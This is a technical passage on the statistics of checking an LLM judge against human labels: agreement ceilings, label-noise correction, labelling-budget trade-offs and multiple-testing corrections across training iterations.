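This assumes that the judge cannot know whose label it has to match. If one person labelled the whole set, a judge trained on other labels by the same person could learn that person's habits and exceed $C$. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) gives this explanation for models that classified a set of brain recordings, labelled by a single team, better than the usual agreement between raters would suggest. On another set, where according to the paper the usual limit should more or less apply, performance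 came close to the top of the 82% to 88% range of agreement between raters found in earlier studies.

### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

Except in the all-or-nothing pattern, $C$ is higher than $A$, so a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. This is because two annotators can disagree when either of them gives the less common label, while a good judge consistently gives the more common label and so disagrees with an annotator only when the annotator doesn't.

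*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed this by simulation. Two simulated annotators both labelled 100 test cases. Each case had a number $x$, and each annotator labelled it "positive" with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The annotators also each labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35. Since the labels were split about evenly, those values correspond to raw agreement of 58% and about 67%. The formula gives a ceiling between 0.58 and 0.70 for $A=0.58$, so the model did nearly as well as any model could.

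They then made the simulation less favourable to the model by giving the annotators different thresholds for "positive", hiding from the model a second variable that the annotators used, and adding random noise to the model's verdicts. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. All eight failures occurred when the model lacked the second variable, and in seven of them its verdicts were also noisy. Giving the annotators more divergent thresholds widened the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

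For decades, the standard view was that a system could not score higher than the agreement between annotators. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six explicit statements of this view, some from prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established it. They also found 20 systems, described in six papers, that had exceeded the supposed limit. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of how to build language-processing tools cheaply, similarly treats each annotator's own score against a reference as an upper bound for systems trained on that person's labels. But if an annotator's errors are random, training on many labels can average them out, and the system can outperform the annotator.

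*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) makes the strongest empirical case for the older view, using 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages that people had labelled negative, neutral or positive. As the Polish training set grew, the classifier's Krippendorff's alpha levelled off at 0.536, just under the annotators' 0.571. The Slovenian classifier stopped at 0.459, just under the annotators' 0.485. But both classifiers exceeded the annotators' agreement on F1, and the Bulgarian classifier exceeded it even on alpha (0.378 against 0.367). Mozetič and colleagues respond that agreement below 0.4 is too low to serve as a bound, which makes their hypothesis hard to refute in the cases that contradict it. Richie and colleagues argue more convincingly that older models usually fell short of annotators because they missed much of what annotators took into account.

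Low agreement does limit what a gold set can measure, but the older view is wrong to put that limit at $A$. A team that puts it there may conclude that a judge at $A$ cannot improve, or that a score above $A$ is a sign of leaked labels, but neither conclusion follows.

### Majority labels and correlations

If the gold set stores the majority vote of several annotators, the ceiling depends on how often that vote gives the more common label. With three annotators, it does so on case $i$ with probability $3m_i^2-2m_i^3$. The upper end of the range rises quickly, but the lower end remains $A$ because a majority vote on an evenly split case is still equally likely to give either label.

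| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling, one label per case | Ceiling, majority of three | Ceiling, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65–0.77 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.65–0.92 |
| 0.81 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.81–0.97 | 0.81–0.99 |

Extra annotators thus help a great deal if disagreement comes from occasional slips on every case, and not at all if it comes from cases on which people are evenly divided. (The next section weighs the cost of several labels per case.)

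Scores on a scale have a similar limit. Suppose that each annotator's score is a shared value plus an independent error, with errors of the same average size for everyone. The correlation $r$ between two annotators is then the share of the variance that comes from the shared value, known as the reliability of the scores. A judge that reproduced the shared value exactly would correlate with one annotator's scores at $\sqrt r$, and no judge could do better. If the gold set stores the average of $k$ annotators, the ceiling is

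$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

The upper end for two-way labels has the same form, since it can be rewritten as $2C-1=\sqrt{2A-1}$.

In conference reviewing, the ceiling on a judge's correlation with reviewers is well above the correlation between the reviewers themselves. Guo's correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer and the average of two others implies a correlation of about 0.15 between two single reviewers. The ceiling is then 0.39 for agreement with one reviewer and 0.59 for agreement with the average of three. A judge that correlated with single reviewers at 0.35 would look poor but would be close to the best possible. In the data sets that Calderon and colleagues collected, human correlations range from 0.41 for ratings of prompts to 0.77 for ratings of skin lesions. If these are correlations between two annotators, the ceilings are 0.64 and 0.88.

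### Estimating the ceiling from few annotators

With three labels per case, the share that went to the more common label overestimates $m_i$. On an evenly split case, where $m_i$ is 0.5, the three labels must split 3–0 or 2–1, so the larger share averages 0.75.

When labels are two-way and each case has two or three of them, the naive estimate averages $(1+A)/2$, whatever the pattern of disagreement. For $A=0.65$ that is 0.825, well above 0.77, the highest value the ceiling can take. The naive estimate is the score of a judge that saw the labels before giving its verdicts, so a team that used it as a target would overestimate how much its judge could improve.

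Three labels per case also provide very little information about where in the range the ceiling lies. If $A=0.65$, annotators will be unanimous on 47.5% of cases under both extreme patterns. With five labels per case, they will be unanimous on 34% of cases under the concentrated pattern and 28% under the even one, a difference that is only just detectable with a few hundred cases.

The problem is worse with many possible labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows this for GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral" by an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita estimates the lowest error any classifier could achieve, which for each text is 1 minus the share of the whole annotator pool that would choose the most common label. Because texts with similar labels tend to divide people in similar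 ways, Inoshita combines information from different texts, and reports results from one method known to err low and another that tends to err high. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated minimum error ranges from 26% to 39%.

That spread makes it very hard to say whether a classifier has reached the ceiling. Unavoidable error made up from 38% to 103% of one classifier's total error, depending on the estimator. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible one, so that estimate must be wrong. The only claim that held up in every check was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. Inoshita also warns against using the same labels to set the ceiling and to score the classifier, and splits each text's annotators into two groups to avoid this.

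A gold set with two or three labels per case therefore supports only a range, computed from $A$, which can be estimated without bias from two or more labels per case. Labelling a small random subset many times would narrow the range.

### How label errors shrink a drop

Let $Q_t$ be the share of cases on which the judge at iteration $t$ gives the label that a large panel would settle on. Suppose that every stored label has the same chance $e$ of being wrong, independently of the judge's mistakes. The judge matches a stored label either when both are right or, with two-way labels, when both are wrong, so

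$$A_t=Q_t(1-e)+(1-Q_t)e=e+(1-2e)\,Q_t .$$

The constant $e$ cancels when the team compares two iterations:

$$A_0-A_t=(1-2e)\,(Q_0-Q_t).$$

If 15% of the labels are wrong, the measured drop in agreement is 0.7 times the true drop, so a true drop of 5 points shows up as 3.5. Annotators with this error rate agree with each other about 74.5% of the time, which is respectable for judgments of quality. Detecting the smaller drop takes a gold set about twice as large, or 639 cases instead of 312 at a flip rate of 10%. A majority vote of three such annotators lowers the error rate to 6%, and the 5-point drop then shows up as 4.4.

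A team can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed drop and both ends of its confidence interval by $1-2e$. Under the same assumptions, this factor equals $\sqrt{2A-1}$, so the team can compute it from the agreement between annotators. For the 200 pairs with $A=0.85$, the factor is 0.84, and the observed four-point drop corresponds to a true drop of 4.8 points. The correction doesn't make the evidence stronger, since the interval widens in proportion.

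By the same equation, $A_t$ understates the judge's accuracy whenever $Q_t$ is above one half. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves the related result that a classifier's accuracy on aggregated human labels is a lower bound on its accuracy on the true labels.

Real label errors are spread less evenly. Labels are almost always right on cases that everyone finds easy, so if the judge gets worse only on those, agreement shows almost the whole drop in accuracy. If the judge changes its verdicts only on cases where annotators split evenly, $1-2e$ is zero and agreement does not change on average. Dividing by one overall factor would exaggerate the drop in the first situation and could not reveal the change in the second. The independence assumption can also fail. If annotators and the judge both overrate long answers, an update that removes this bias from the judge will lower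 its agreement with the labels, and one that strengthens it may raise agreement.

The ceiling on agreement is constant for a fixed set, but on a refreshed set it can fall by itself as the agent's outputs become more alike. A later section discusses this.

### Comparing the judge with people

Since the ceiling is hard to estimate, many papers instead compare the judge with a human reference, usually the agreement that individual annotators achieve. The result depends on how they compute that reference. *R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write instructions for a robot, using a judge that rewards instructions equivalent to an expert's. Three people and three models scored the same 100 responses. On average, each person matched the human majority on 94.7 responses. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the judge used in training, matched it on 90, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 91 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 93. On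 these figures, all three models are slightly worse than a person.

But each annotator's own label counted towards the majority, unlike the models' labels. When two people outvote a third, two of the three match the majority automatically. If no response split the annotators three ways, an average of 94.7 means that 16 responses split them two to one. On average, two annotators then agreed on only 89.3 of the 100 responses. With two-way labels, including the annotator in a majority of three always turns an average pairwise agreement of $A$ into $(1+A)/2$, the same inflated figure as the naive ceiling, so three people tossing coins would score 75% on average.

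The judge's 90 is also not directly comparable with 89.3, because a majority vote is a steadier target than one person's label. A fairer comparison uses the judge's average agreement with individual annotators. For the training judge, this lies between 84.7 and 91.3, depending on whether its ten misses fell on unanimous or split responses. Wu and colleagues report that annotators also found the missed cases ambiguous, which suggests a figure towards the higher end. The judge may therefore agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, which is a better result than the published comparison suggests.

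The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues avoids the problem by leaving out one annotator at a time. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 cases, and works as follows:

1. Exclude annotator $j$. On each case, compute the share of the remaining annotators whose label matches the judge's, and the share whose label matches annotator $j$'s.
2. Credit the judge if its share is at least as high as the annotator's, and credit the annotator if the reverse holds. A tie credits both. Averaging over cases gives the judge's advantage probability $\rho^f_j$ and the annotator's $\rho^h_j$.
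3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f_j$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h_j-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the fact that a judge costs less than a person, so it may be slightly worse and still be worth using.
4. Repeat for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at 5%, even when the tests depend on each other.
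5. Compute the winning rate, the share of annotators against whom the judge's result is significant. If it is at least one half, the judge passes.

Suppose three annotators label a case pass, pass and fail, and the judge labels it pass. If we leave out the third annotator, the judge matches both remaining labels and the annotator matches neither, so only the judge gets credit. If we leave out either of the others, the judge and that annotator each match one remaining label, so both get credit.

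The test checks whether a judge can replace a person at one point in time, and its result is too coarse for tracking. With three annotators, the winning rate can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, and a judge that passes comfortably at the start could lose several points of agreement and still pass. For comparing judges, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average of $\rho^f_j$ over all annotators, which changes in much smaller steps. A team could compute this average alongside $A_t$ at every iteration if the log keeps each annotator's label.

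Individual labels also let a team separate clear cases from contested ones. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a set of dialogues by professional writers. Five annotators compared each model-written turn with the original. The table shows the share of cases on which a judge matched the most common human label.

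| Human consensus | Yes-or-no judge | Judge on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five gave the winning label | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

Both judges did better where annotators agreed, as expected given the ceiling that disagreement sets. But the five-point judge still missed 37% of the cases on which all five annotators gave the same score. Annotator disagreement cannot explain those misses, so the problem is in the judge. An overall average would have made it easy to blame the labels instead.

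For the same reason, a loss of agreement on unanimous cases is the clearest sign of a worse judge. However, a few annotators can agree by chance on a case that isn't clear. If $A=0.65$ and the disagreement is concentrated, 37% of the cases on which three annotators agree are actually evenly split. With five annotators, this falls to 13%.

### Noise or a difference of opinion

The calculations so far treat the more common label as the right one and every other label as an error. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes every case has a single true label, when people may disagree because the question is subjective or has several plausible answers.

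In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagreed on response pairs in two large datasets. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences over length were the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in 14% and 24%. Overall, the researchers attribute more than 75% of disagreements to taste or ambiguity.

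This is good evidence that people had something to disagree about, but weaker evidence that each label expressed a settled opinion. The researchers identified the causes by interpretation, and agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6). Annotators could also have labelled a pair carelessly even if one response was much longer. A more direct test is to give the same person the same case twice, because random slips make people contradict themselves and stable differences of opinion do not.

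Mozetič and colleagues have data of this kind, which suggests that both happen. Two people labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Their self-agreement alphas were 0.59 and 0.76, so neither was fully consistent. If they had differed only through slips, their agreement with each other should have been roughly between those two figures, but the alpha between annotators for German was 0.344.

Opinions may also differ between groups of annotators, in which case the outcome depends on whom the team hires. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled every pair of responses in MultiPref. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where each was unanimous. They gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. The second figure could arise even if experts and crowd workers had the same preferences. If all four annotators came from a single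 pool and each picked the more popular response 82% of the time, the two groups would still choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both were unanimous.

Jha's results for AI judges are more suggestive. Three open-weight models all agreed more with the crowd's majority label than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. This could happen if the crowd's majority labels had fewer errors. By the equation for $A_t$, the gap would then be $2Q_t-1$ times the difference in label error rates, so better judges would have larger gaps. Jha withdrew this explanation because the judge that contradicted itself most when the responses swapped places had the largest gap. With only three judges and widely overlapping confidence intervals, this is weak evidence against the explanation. Whatever the cause, a gap of 4 to 7 points is as large as the drops a team hopes to detect, so switching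 from crowd workers to experts partway through a run could create or hide one.

The two views explain the same drop differently. If disagreement is noise, the judge has become worse, the true drop is larger than the observed one, and more labels per case will show it more clearly. If disagreement reflects opinion, the judge may have moved from one group's preferences to another's. Suppose the stored labels came from crowd workers, and experts chose the opposite winner in all eight lost pairs from the earlier example. Re-scoring against the experts' labels would then show a four-point rise. More labels from the same crowd would only measure its preference more precisely, and the team would have to decide whose preference the agent should learn.

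To tell these situations apart, a team can record each annotator's group and compute $A_t$ for each group on clear and contested cases separately. If agreement falls on clear cases against every group's labels, the judge has become worse on either view. If it falls only on contested cases for one group, with a matching rise for another, the judge's taste has changed. If it falls on contested cases for all groups, noise is the simpler explanation, and the correction for label error applies.

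## Spending a fixed labelling budget

Label errors make a drop in the judge's accuracy look smaller. A team with money for more labels can respond by buying second and third labels for the cases it already has, or by having people label new cases once each. Labelling new cases is nearly always better for comparing two versions of a judge.

### One label on many cases

Suppose again that the judge's accuracy falls by five points at a flip rate of 10%, and that each annotator is wrong on 15% of cases. The table shows what is needed to detect the drop with 80% power if the team stores the majority verdict for cases with several labels.

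| Labels per case | Error rate of the stored label | Drop as measured | Cases needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 3.5 points | 639 | 639 |
| Two, plus a third if they differ | 6% | 4.4 points | 405 | 913 |
| Three | 6% | 4.4 points | 405 | 1,215 |
| Five | 3% | 4.7 points | 348 | 1,740 |

Labelling each case three times instead of once lets the team use 1.6 times fewer cases but takes 1.9 times as many labels. Triple labelling takes more labels in total at any error rate. If one annotator errs with probability $e$, taking the majority of three multiplies the measured drop by $1+2e(1-e)$, which never exceeds 1.5. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so it falls by a factor of at most 2.25, while each case needs three times as many labels. Asking for the third label only when the first two differ reduces the total, but it still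 takes more labels than labelling each case once.

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove this more generally for two classifiers that each give one of two verdicts, such as two versions of a pass-or-fail judge. If the budget is large enough, one label per case gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate classifier. For small budgets, they calculated the exact probabilities under nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exception. In the example above, the wrong version would appear more accurate about 0.3% of the time with 600 labels on 600 cases, and about 2% of the time with 600 labels on 200 cases.

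### When the result fails

Dorner and Hardt assume that unlabelled cases cost almost nothing. That is true of outputs recorded during training, but not of tasks that an expert has to write or that take an agent hours in a real environment. In the example, collecting three labels per case becomes cheaper overall once producing a case costs about two and a half times as much as labelling it.

They also assume that, on every case, an annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If 70% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a majority vote of three will produce the wrong label on 78% of such cases, and a vote of five on 84%. Adding labels per case makes this worse and labelling more cases doesn't help, so the team needs clearer instructions or different annotators.

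A subtler failure occurs when annotators err more often on the lost cases than on the gained ones. Suppose the new judge loses 7.5% of cases and gains 2.5%, but many annotators share a weakness it has picked up, so the labels are right on only 60% of the lost cases and 95% of the gained ones. The shrinking factor, $1-2e$, is then 0.2 for the losses and 0.9 for the gains. The losses count for $0.2\times7.5=1.5$ points and the gains for $0.9\times2.5=2.25$, so agreement appears to rise by 0.75 points. Labelling more cases once each would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. With five labels per case, the measured change has the right sign, but the drop is only 0.2 points.

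One person usually labels many cases and brings the same habits to all of them. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) recommends a single judgment per summary for comparing systems, but only if enough different annotators take part. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring these shared habits. They drew simulated samples from real ratings of online comments, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Separating two models by accuracy took 2,500 labels when the simulation kept the batches together, but only 500 when it ignored who had rated what. One label per comment was the best choice in both cases, so the remedy is to spread the single labels over many annotators.

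On another dataset, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety, the same simulation favoured 40 labels per case, even for accuracy. The apparent conflict with Dorner and Hardt probably comes from a difference in set-up. Pandita and colleagues simulate a model's verdict on each case by resampling as many human ratings as there are gold labels and taking the most common one. Extra labels therefore make the models' verdicts more stable, as well as the gold set. They would not stabilise the verdicts of a judge that gives only one per case.

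Many labels per case are worthwhile if the team wants to know how closely a judge's probabilities match the share of people who would give each label. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), even a set of 1,000 cases needed at least 25 raters per case to separate two models by their average distance from the human ratings. More cases with fewer ratings each worked better when the measure was how often one model came closer than the other. A few raters per case can be enough to estimate a correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of explanations for what individual neurons in a neural network respond to, tested this before paying for its main survey. One or two raters per input gave the lowest error at most budgets, and the study used two raters for each of 90 inputs per neuron.

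### A small subset with two labels

A set with one label per case contains no information on how often annotators disagree, so a team cannot estimate the agreement ceiling or the factor by which label errors shrink a drop. Adding more cases with one label each makes $A_t$ more precise but no closer to the judge's true accuracy, so Dorner and Hardt exempt studies that need an exact error rate from their advice. They also suggest collecting several labels on a small initial sample to find out whether the instructions work.

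The team can estimate the shrinking factor by giving a random subset of cases to a second annotator. Suppose the two labels match on 75 of 100 cases. If errors are equally likely on every case, the shrinking factor is about 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.82. A measured drop of 3.5 points then corresponds to a true drop of 4.3 to 6.1 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the 3.5 itself. In the example, the whole design uses 739 labels, compared with 1,215 for three labels on every case.

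### Labelling only the cases that flip

A team can save much more by waiting to label cases until it has two versions of the judge to compare. Cases where both versions give the same verdict cancel out of the comparison, so wrong or missing labels on them don't affect the result.

The team therefore keeps a large pool of unlabelled outputs, runs both versions on all of it and sends only the flipped cases to annotators. With 3,000 cases and a flip rate of 10%, annotators label 300. If $\ell$ of the 300 are losses and $g$ are gains, agreement across the pool has fallen by $(\ell-g)/3000$, the same result as labelling all 3,000 would give. The change becomes significant under McNemar's test once the split reaches 167 to 133, a drop of 1.1 points. At 80% power, the smallest detectable drop is 1.6 points, compared with about 5 points for 300 labels on randomly chosen cases. A team that only needed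 to detect a five-point drop could run both versions on 312 cases and label about 31.

If there are too many flipped cases to label them all, the team can label a random sample. If a share $p$ of the sample are losses, the estimated drop is $f(2p-1)$, where $f$ is the flip rate in the pool.

This method measures the change in agreement but not its level. A two-point drop might be from 90% to 88% or from 70% to 68%, and the team cannot tell which from the flipped cases. It still needs a labelled random sample to estimate the starting agreement, $A_0$, and can then subtract the drop. With 300 randomly sampled cases and 82% agreement, the starting level is uncertain by about four points in either direction, even if the change is known to within about one point.

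Flipped cases also tend to be close, and annotators make more mistakes on close cases. If annotators mislabel 25% of the flipped cases, the measured drop is half the true drop, whatever the error rate in the rest of the pool. The second labels used to estimate the shrinking factor should therefore come from flipped cases too.

The savings are smaller for a judge whose verdicts vary a lot between runs, because annotators then spend much of their time on cases that flipped by chance. The savings also shrink over a long training run. Some cases that flip between iterations 0 and 5 will not have flipped between iterations 0 and 4, so each comparison needs some new labels. In the worst case, ten comparisons with 300 different flips each would require labels for the whole pool. Annotators should follow the same instructions throughout and not see the judge's verdicts.

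### Filling in for missing labels with model scores

Several methods combine a few human labels with many model scores. They were designed to estimate how good the agent's outputs are, which is different from how well the judge agrees with people.

The basic idea is to let the judge score all $N$ outputs, have people score a random $n$ of them, and use those $n$ to correct the judge's average:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(h_j-J(x_j)\bigr).$$

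Here $\hat\theta$ estimates the average score people would have given to all $N$ outputs. If the judge is too lenient by 0.1 on average, the second term subtracts about 0.1. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes it less precise.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a two-stage sampling design with a formula for the number of human ratings. Let $n^*$ be the number that a study would need without a judge, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the human ratings, $\rho$ the correlation between those ratings and the ones predicted from the judge's scores, and $\pi=n/N$ the share of outputs that people rate. The design is as precise as $n^*$ human ratings if

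$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^*}=\frac1N\left[\sigma^2+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\right],$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^*-\rho^2}.$$

In Kim's example, where $n^*=200$ and $\rho^2=0.7$, 65 human ratings are enough when there are 2,000 judge scores. As the number of judge scores $N$ grows, the number of human ratings needed approaches a floor of $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, here 60, so further judge scores soon stop helping. $\rho^2$ has to be estimated from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will have too few human ratings.

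Kim also shows how to divide the human ratings between kinds of output where the judge predicts them well and kinds where it predicts them badly. For two groups of 500 outputs with $\rho^2$ of 0.8 and 0.3, the design that needs the fewest ratings has people rate 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second. Rating the same share of both groups would take 102 ratings instead of 94, so the gain is modest. It was at most 12.9% across the combinations Kim tried.

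The savings are much smaller when the agent is as good as its judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, unless it models how the scores depend on the individual prompt. The paper also proves that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true scores on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

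For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks and the judge's verdict is right on 95%, so the judge errs as often as the agent fails. At best, the judge catches every failure and wrongly fails another 5% of attempts. Half of its fail verdicts are then wrong, and $\rho^2$ is 0.47. If it instead errs by passing every failed attempt, it catches no failures and saves no labels. In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a saving of more than half, and only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. The method will therefore save fewer and fewer labels as an agent improves during training if the judge stays the same.

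To apply the method to judge-human agreement, a team must replace the human score with a 1 if the judge matched the human label and a 0 if it did not. The judge's own verdict cannot predict this value, because a judge always agrees with itself. A second model can help, since the judge is more likely to be wrong on cases where the two models disagree. With two possible verdicts, the theorem applies directly, so a second model that agrees with people no more often than the judge does can save at most half of the labels. Most teams will face this limit, because they would normally use the better model as the judge.

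The realistic saving is even smaller. If both models agree with people on 80% of cases and their errors are unrelated, $\rho^2$ is 0.26, so the second model saves at most 26% of the labels. If they share half of their errors, the maximum saving falls to 14%. Arawjo advises against using a judge to supplement human ratings when the squared correlation is below 0.2. Arawjo adds that comparisons between paired conditions need human labels on the same items in each condition, which re-scoring a fixed set provides.

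*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also estimates the agent's success rate. It corrects the pass rate reported by the judge, using the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a human-labelled calibration set. If a gold set has pass-or-fail labels, the same labels can be used both to check the judge and to correct the agent's measured progress, provided that the judge's error rates are the same on the agent's current outputs as on the gold set.

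Replacing annotators with a panel of AI judges does not avoid these limits. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the votes of 32 models with dense human labels on three language-inference tasks. The panel's votes matched the distribution of human labels about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item would have. They estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number past about four, because errors that the models share do not average out. This result concerns the distribution of labels rather than agreement. The judge under test probably also shares some of the panel's errors, and a gold set labelled by such a panel would count those errors as correct.

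### Choosing which cases to label

Two related papers estimate judge-human agreement and try to use fewer labels by choosing cases carefully. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) measures agreement by the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the judge's scores and human scores. It derives a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that an estimate is far from the true value, and uses it to calculate how many labels are needed for the estimated ICC to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability $1-\delta$. The bound assumes normally distributed scores, a fairly large sample and an ICC not close to 1.

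Under these assumptions, with one human score and one judge score per case, the estimated ICC has a variance of about $(1-R^2)^2/n$, where $R$ is the true ICC. A Chernoff bound for a normal variable then gives

$$n\ge\frac{2(1-R^2)^2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an ICC of 0.7, about 192 labels give an estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability, and about 770 give one within 0.05. These counts come from Chernoff bounds, which are conservative, and the usual normal interval would need about half as many labels. Judge scores that cluster at the top of a five-point scale are far from normally distributed, so for such scores these numbers are rough guidance.

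Unell and colleagues also compared seven ways of choosing cases to annotate, using cheap model scores available for every case. The methods included random and stratified sampling, query by committee (which favours cases on which several models disagree), a stratified version of query by committee, and sampling based on clusters, density and maximum variation. Cluster sampling worked best and improved the ICC estimate by up to 31% when labels were scarce.

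A follow-up, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler rule. It draws 20 random subsets, calculates the judge's agreement with several other models on each, and sends annotators the subset where that agreement is closest to the agreement across all cases. Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, this lowered the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and matched random selection's error with 32.5% fewer labels. In one medical example, where expert time costs $500 per hour, cutting the number of labels from 50 to 25 would save about $1,000.

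These gains apply to very small sets. The tests used between 5 and 50 labels, and a single selection by this rule beat a random one only 54% of the time. At 50 labels, it did no better than chance. The paper also applied the correction method from the previous subsection to agreement itself, using a few human labels to adjust the judge's agreement with other models. That baseline got worse relative to random selection as the budget grew, possibly because it applied the full correction even when the models' scores tracked the human ones only weakly.

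These selection rules also fit poorly with a frozen gold set. *Metric Match* picks a subset that is representative for one judge, but it may not be representative for the judge at iteration 10. Query by committee is worse because it fills the set with contested cases, which understates agreement unless the team weights each case to account for its chance of selection. Random sampling within strata is safer for a set of several hundred cases that has to work for many versions of a judge.

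## Testing for a drop at every iteration

The sample sizes given so far are for a single comparison. A team that tests at every iteration and acts on the first significant result has a chance of a false alarm well above 5%.

### More tests, more false alarms

If agreement in the population has not changed, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$ chance of producing at least one false alarm.

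Tests on one gold set share the same labels and first-iteration verdicts, so they are not independent, and the chance of a false alarm is lower than 64%. How much lower depends on how the judge changes. If it changes once and then stays the same, the twenty comparisons with $J_0$ amount to one test, and the chance is 5%. If each update flips a few more verdicts at random, the chance is about 25%. If every version, including $J_0$, is an independent variation on one underlying judge, the chance is about 42%.

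The 25% figure comes from the theory of clinical trials, where researchers test data repeatedly as it accumulates. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found in simulations that testing twice without correction gave a false-alarm rate above 8%, and testing four times gave about 11%. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, puts the rate for five tests at about 19%, but the standard calculation gives 14% for five equally spaced tests and 19% for ten.

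Using the same gold set at every iteration also makes false alarms persist. If the set happens to contain too many cases that later versions of the judge get wrong, the test may raise an alarm at iterations 7, 8 and 9, but those three alarms are only slightly better evidence of a real drop than one would be.

Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this kind of overlap for 66 image classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were unrelated. By accounting for this similarity, they could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models on the same test set. Successive versions of one judge are probably more alike than classifiers from different research groups, so their tests should overlap even more.

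### The cost in labels

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, applied to iterations instead of subgroups. With twenty planned iterations, each test uses a significance level of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, however much the tests overlap. A team that does not know how long training will last can use a shrinking level, such as $0.05/(t(t+1))$ at iteration $t$. These levels add up to 5% over unlimited iterations, so the 5% limit holds whenever the team stops.

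The table shows how many cases each plan needs to detect a five-point drop at a given iteration with 80% power, if 10% of verdicts have flipped since iteration 0.

| Plan | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| One test at one planned iteration | 312 |
| Twenty tests, threshold adjusted for overlap | 491 to 560 |
| Twenty tests, Bonferroni correction | 595 |
| No planned end, shrinking level | 378 at iteration 1; 753 at iteration 10; 876 at iteration 20 |

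Twenty tests therefore require about twice as many labels as one, and a hundred would require only 2.4 times as many as one. The adjusted thresholds require fewer labels than Bonferroni, but the right one depends on how the judge will change, which the team does not know in advance. The two figures in that row are for the 25% and 42% patterns above.

All these plans assume that nobody uses the results to shape the next judge. If the team rewrites the judge's prompt after every alarm and keeps whichever version passes, it will partly be selecting for luck on those cases. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case in which a developer started from the best possible model and proposed 50 changes, all harmful, using each test result to choose the next change. With 100 test cases and no correction, the developer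 got at least one change approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the test results showed an improvement of at least 0.02 on the accuracy measure, although the true value had fallen by 0.025.

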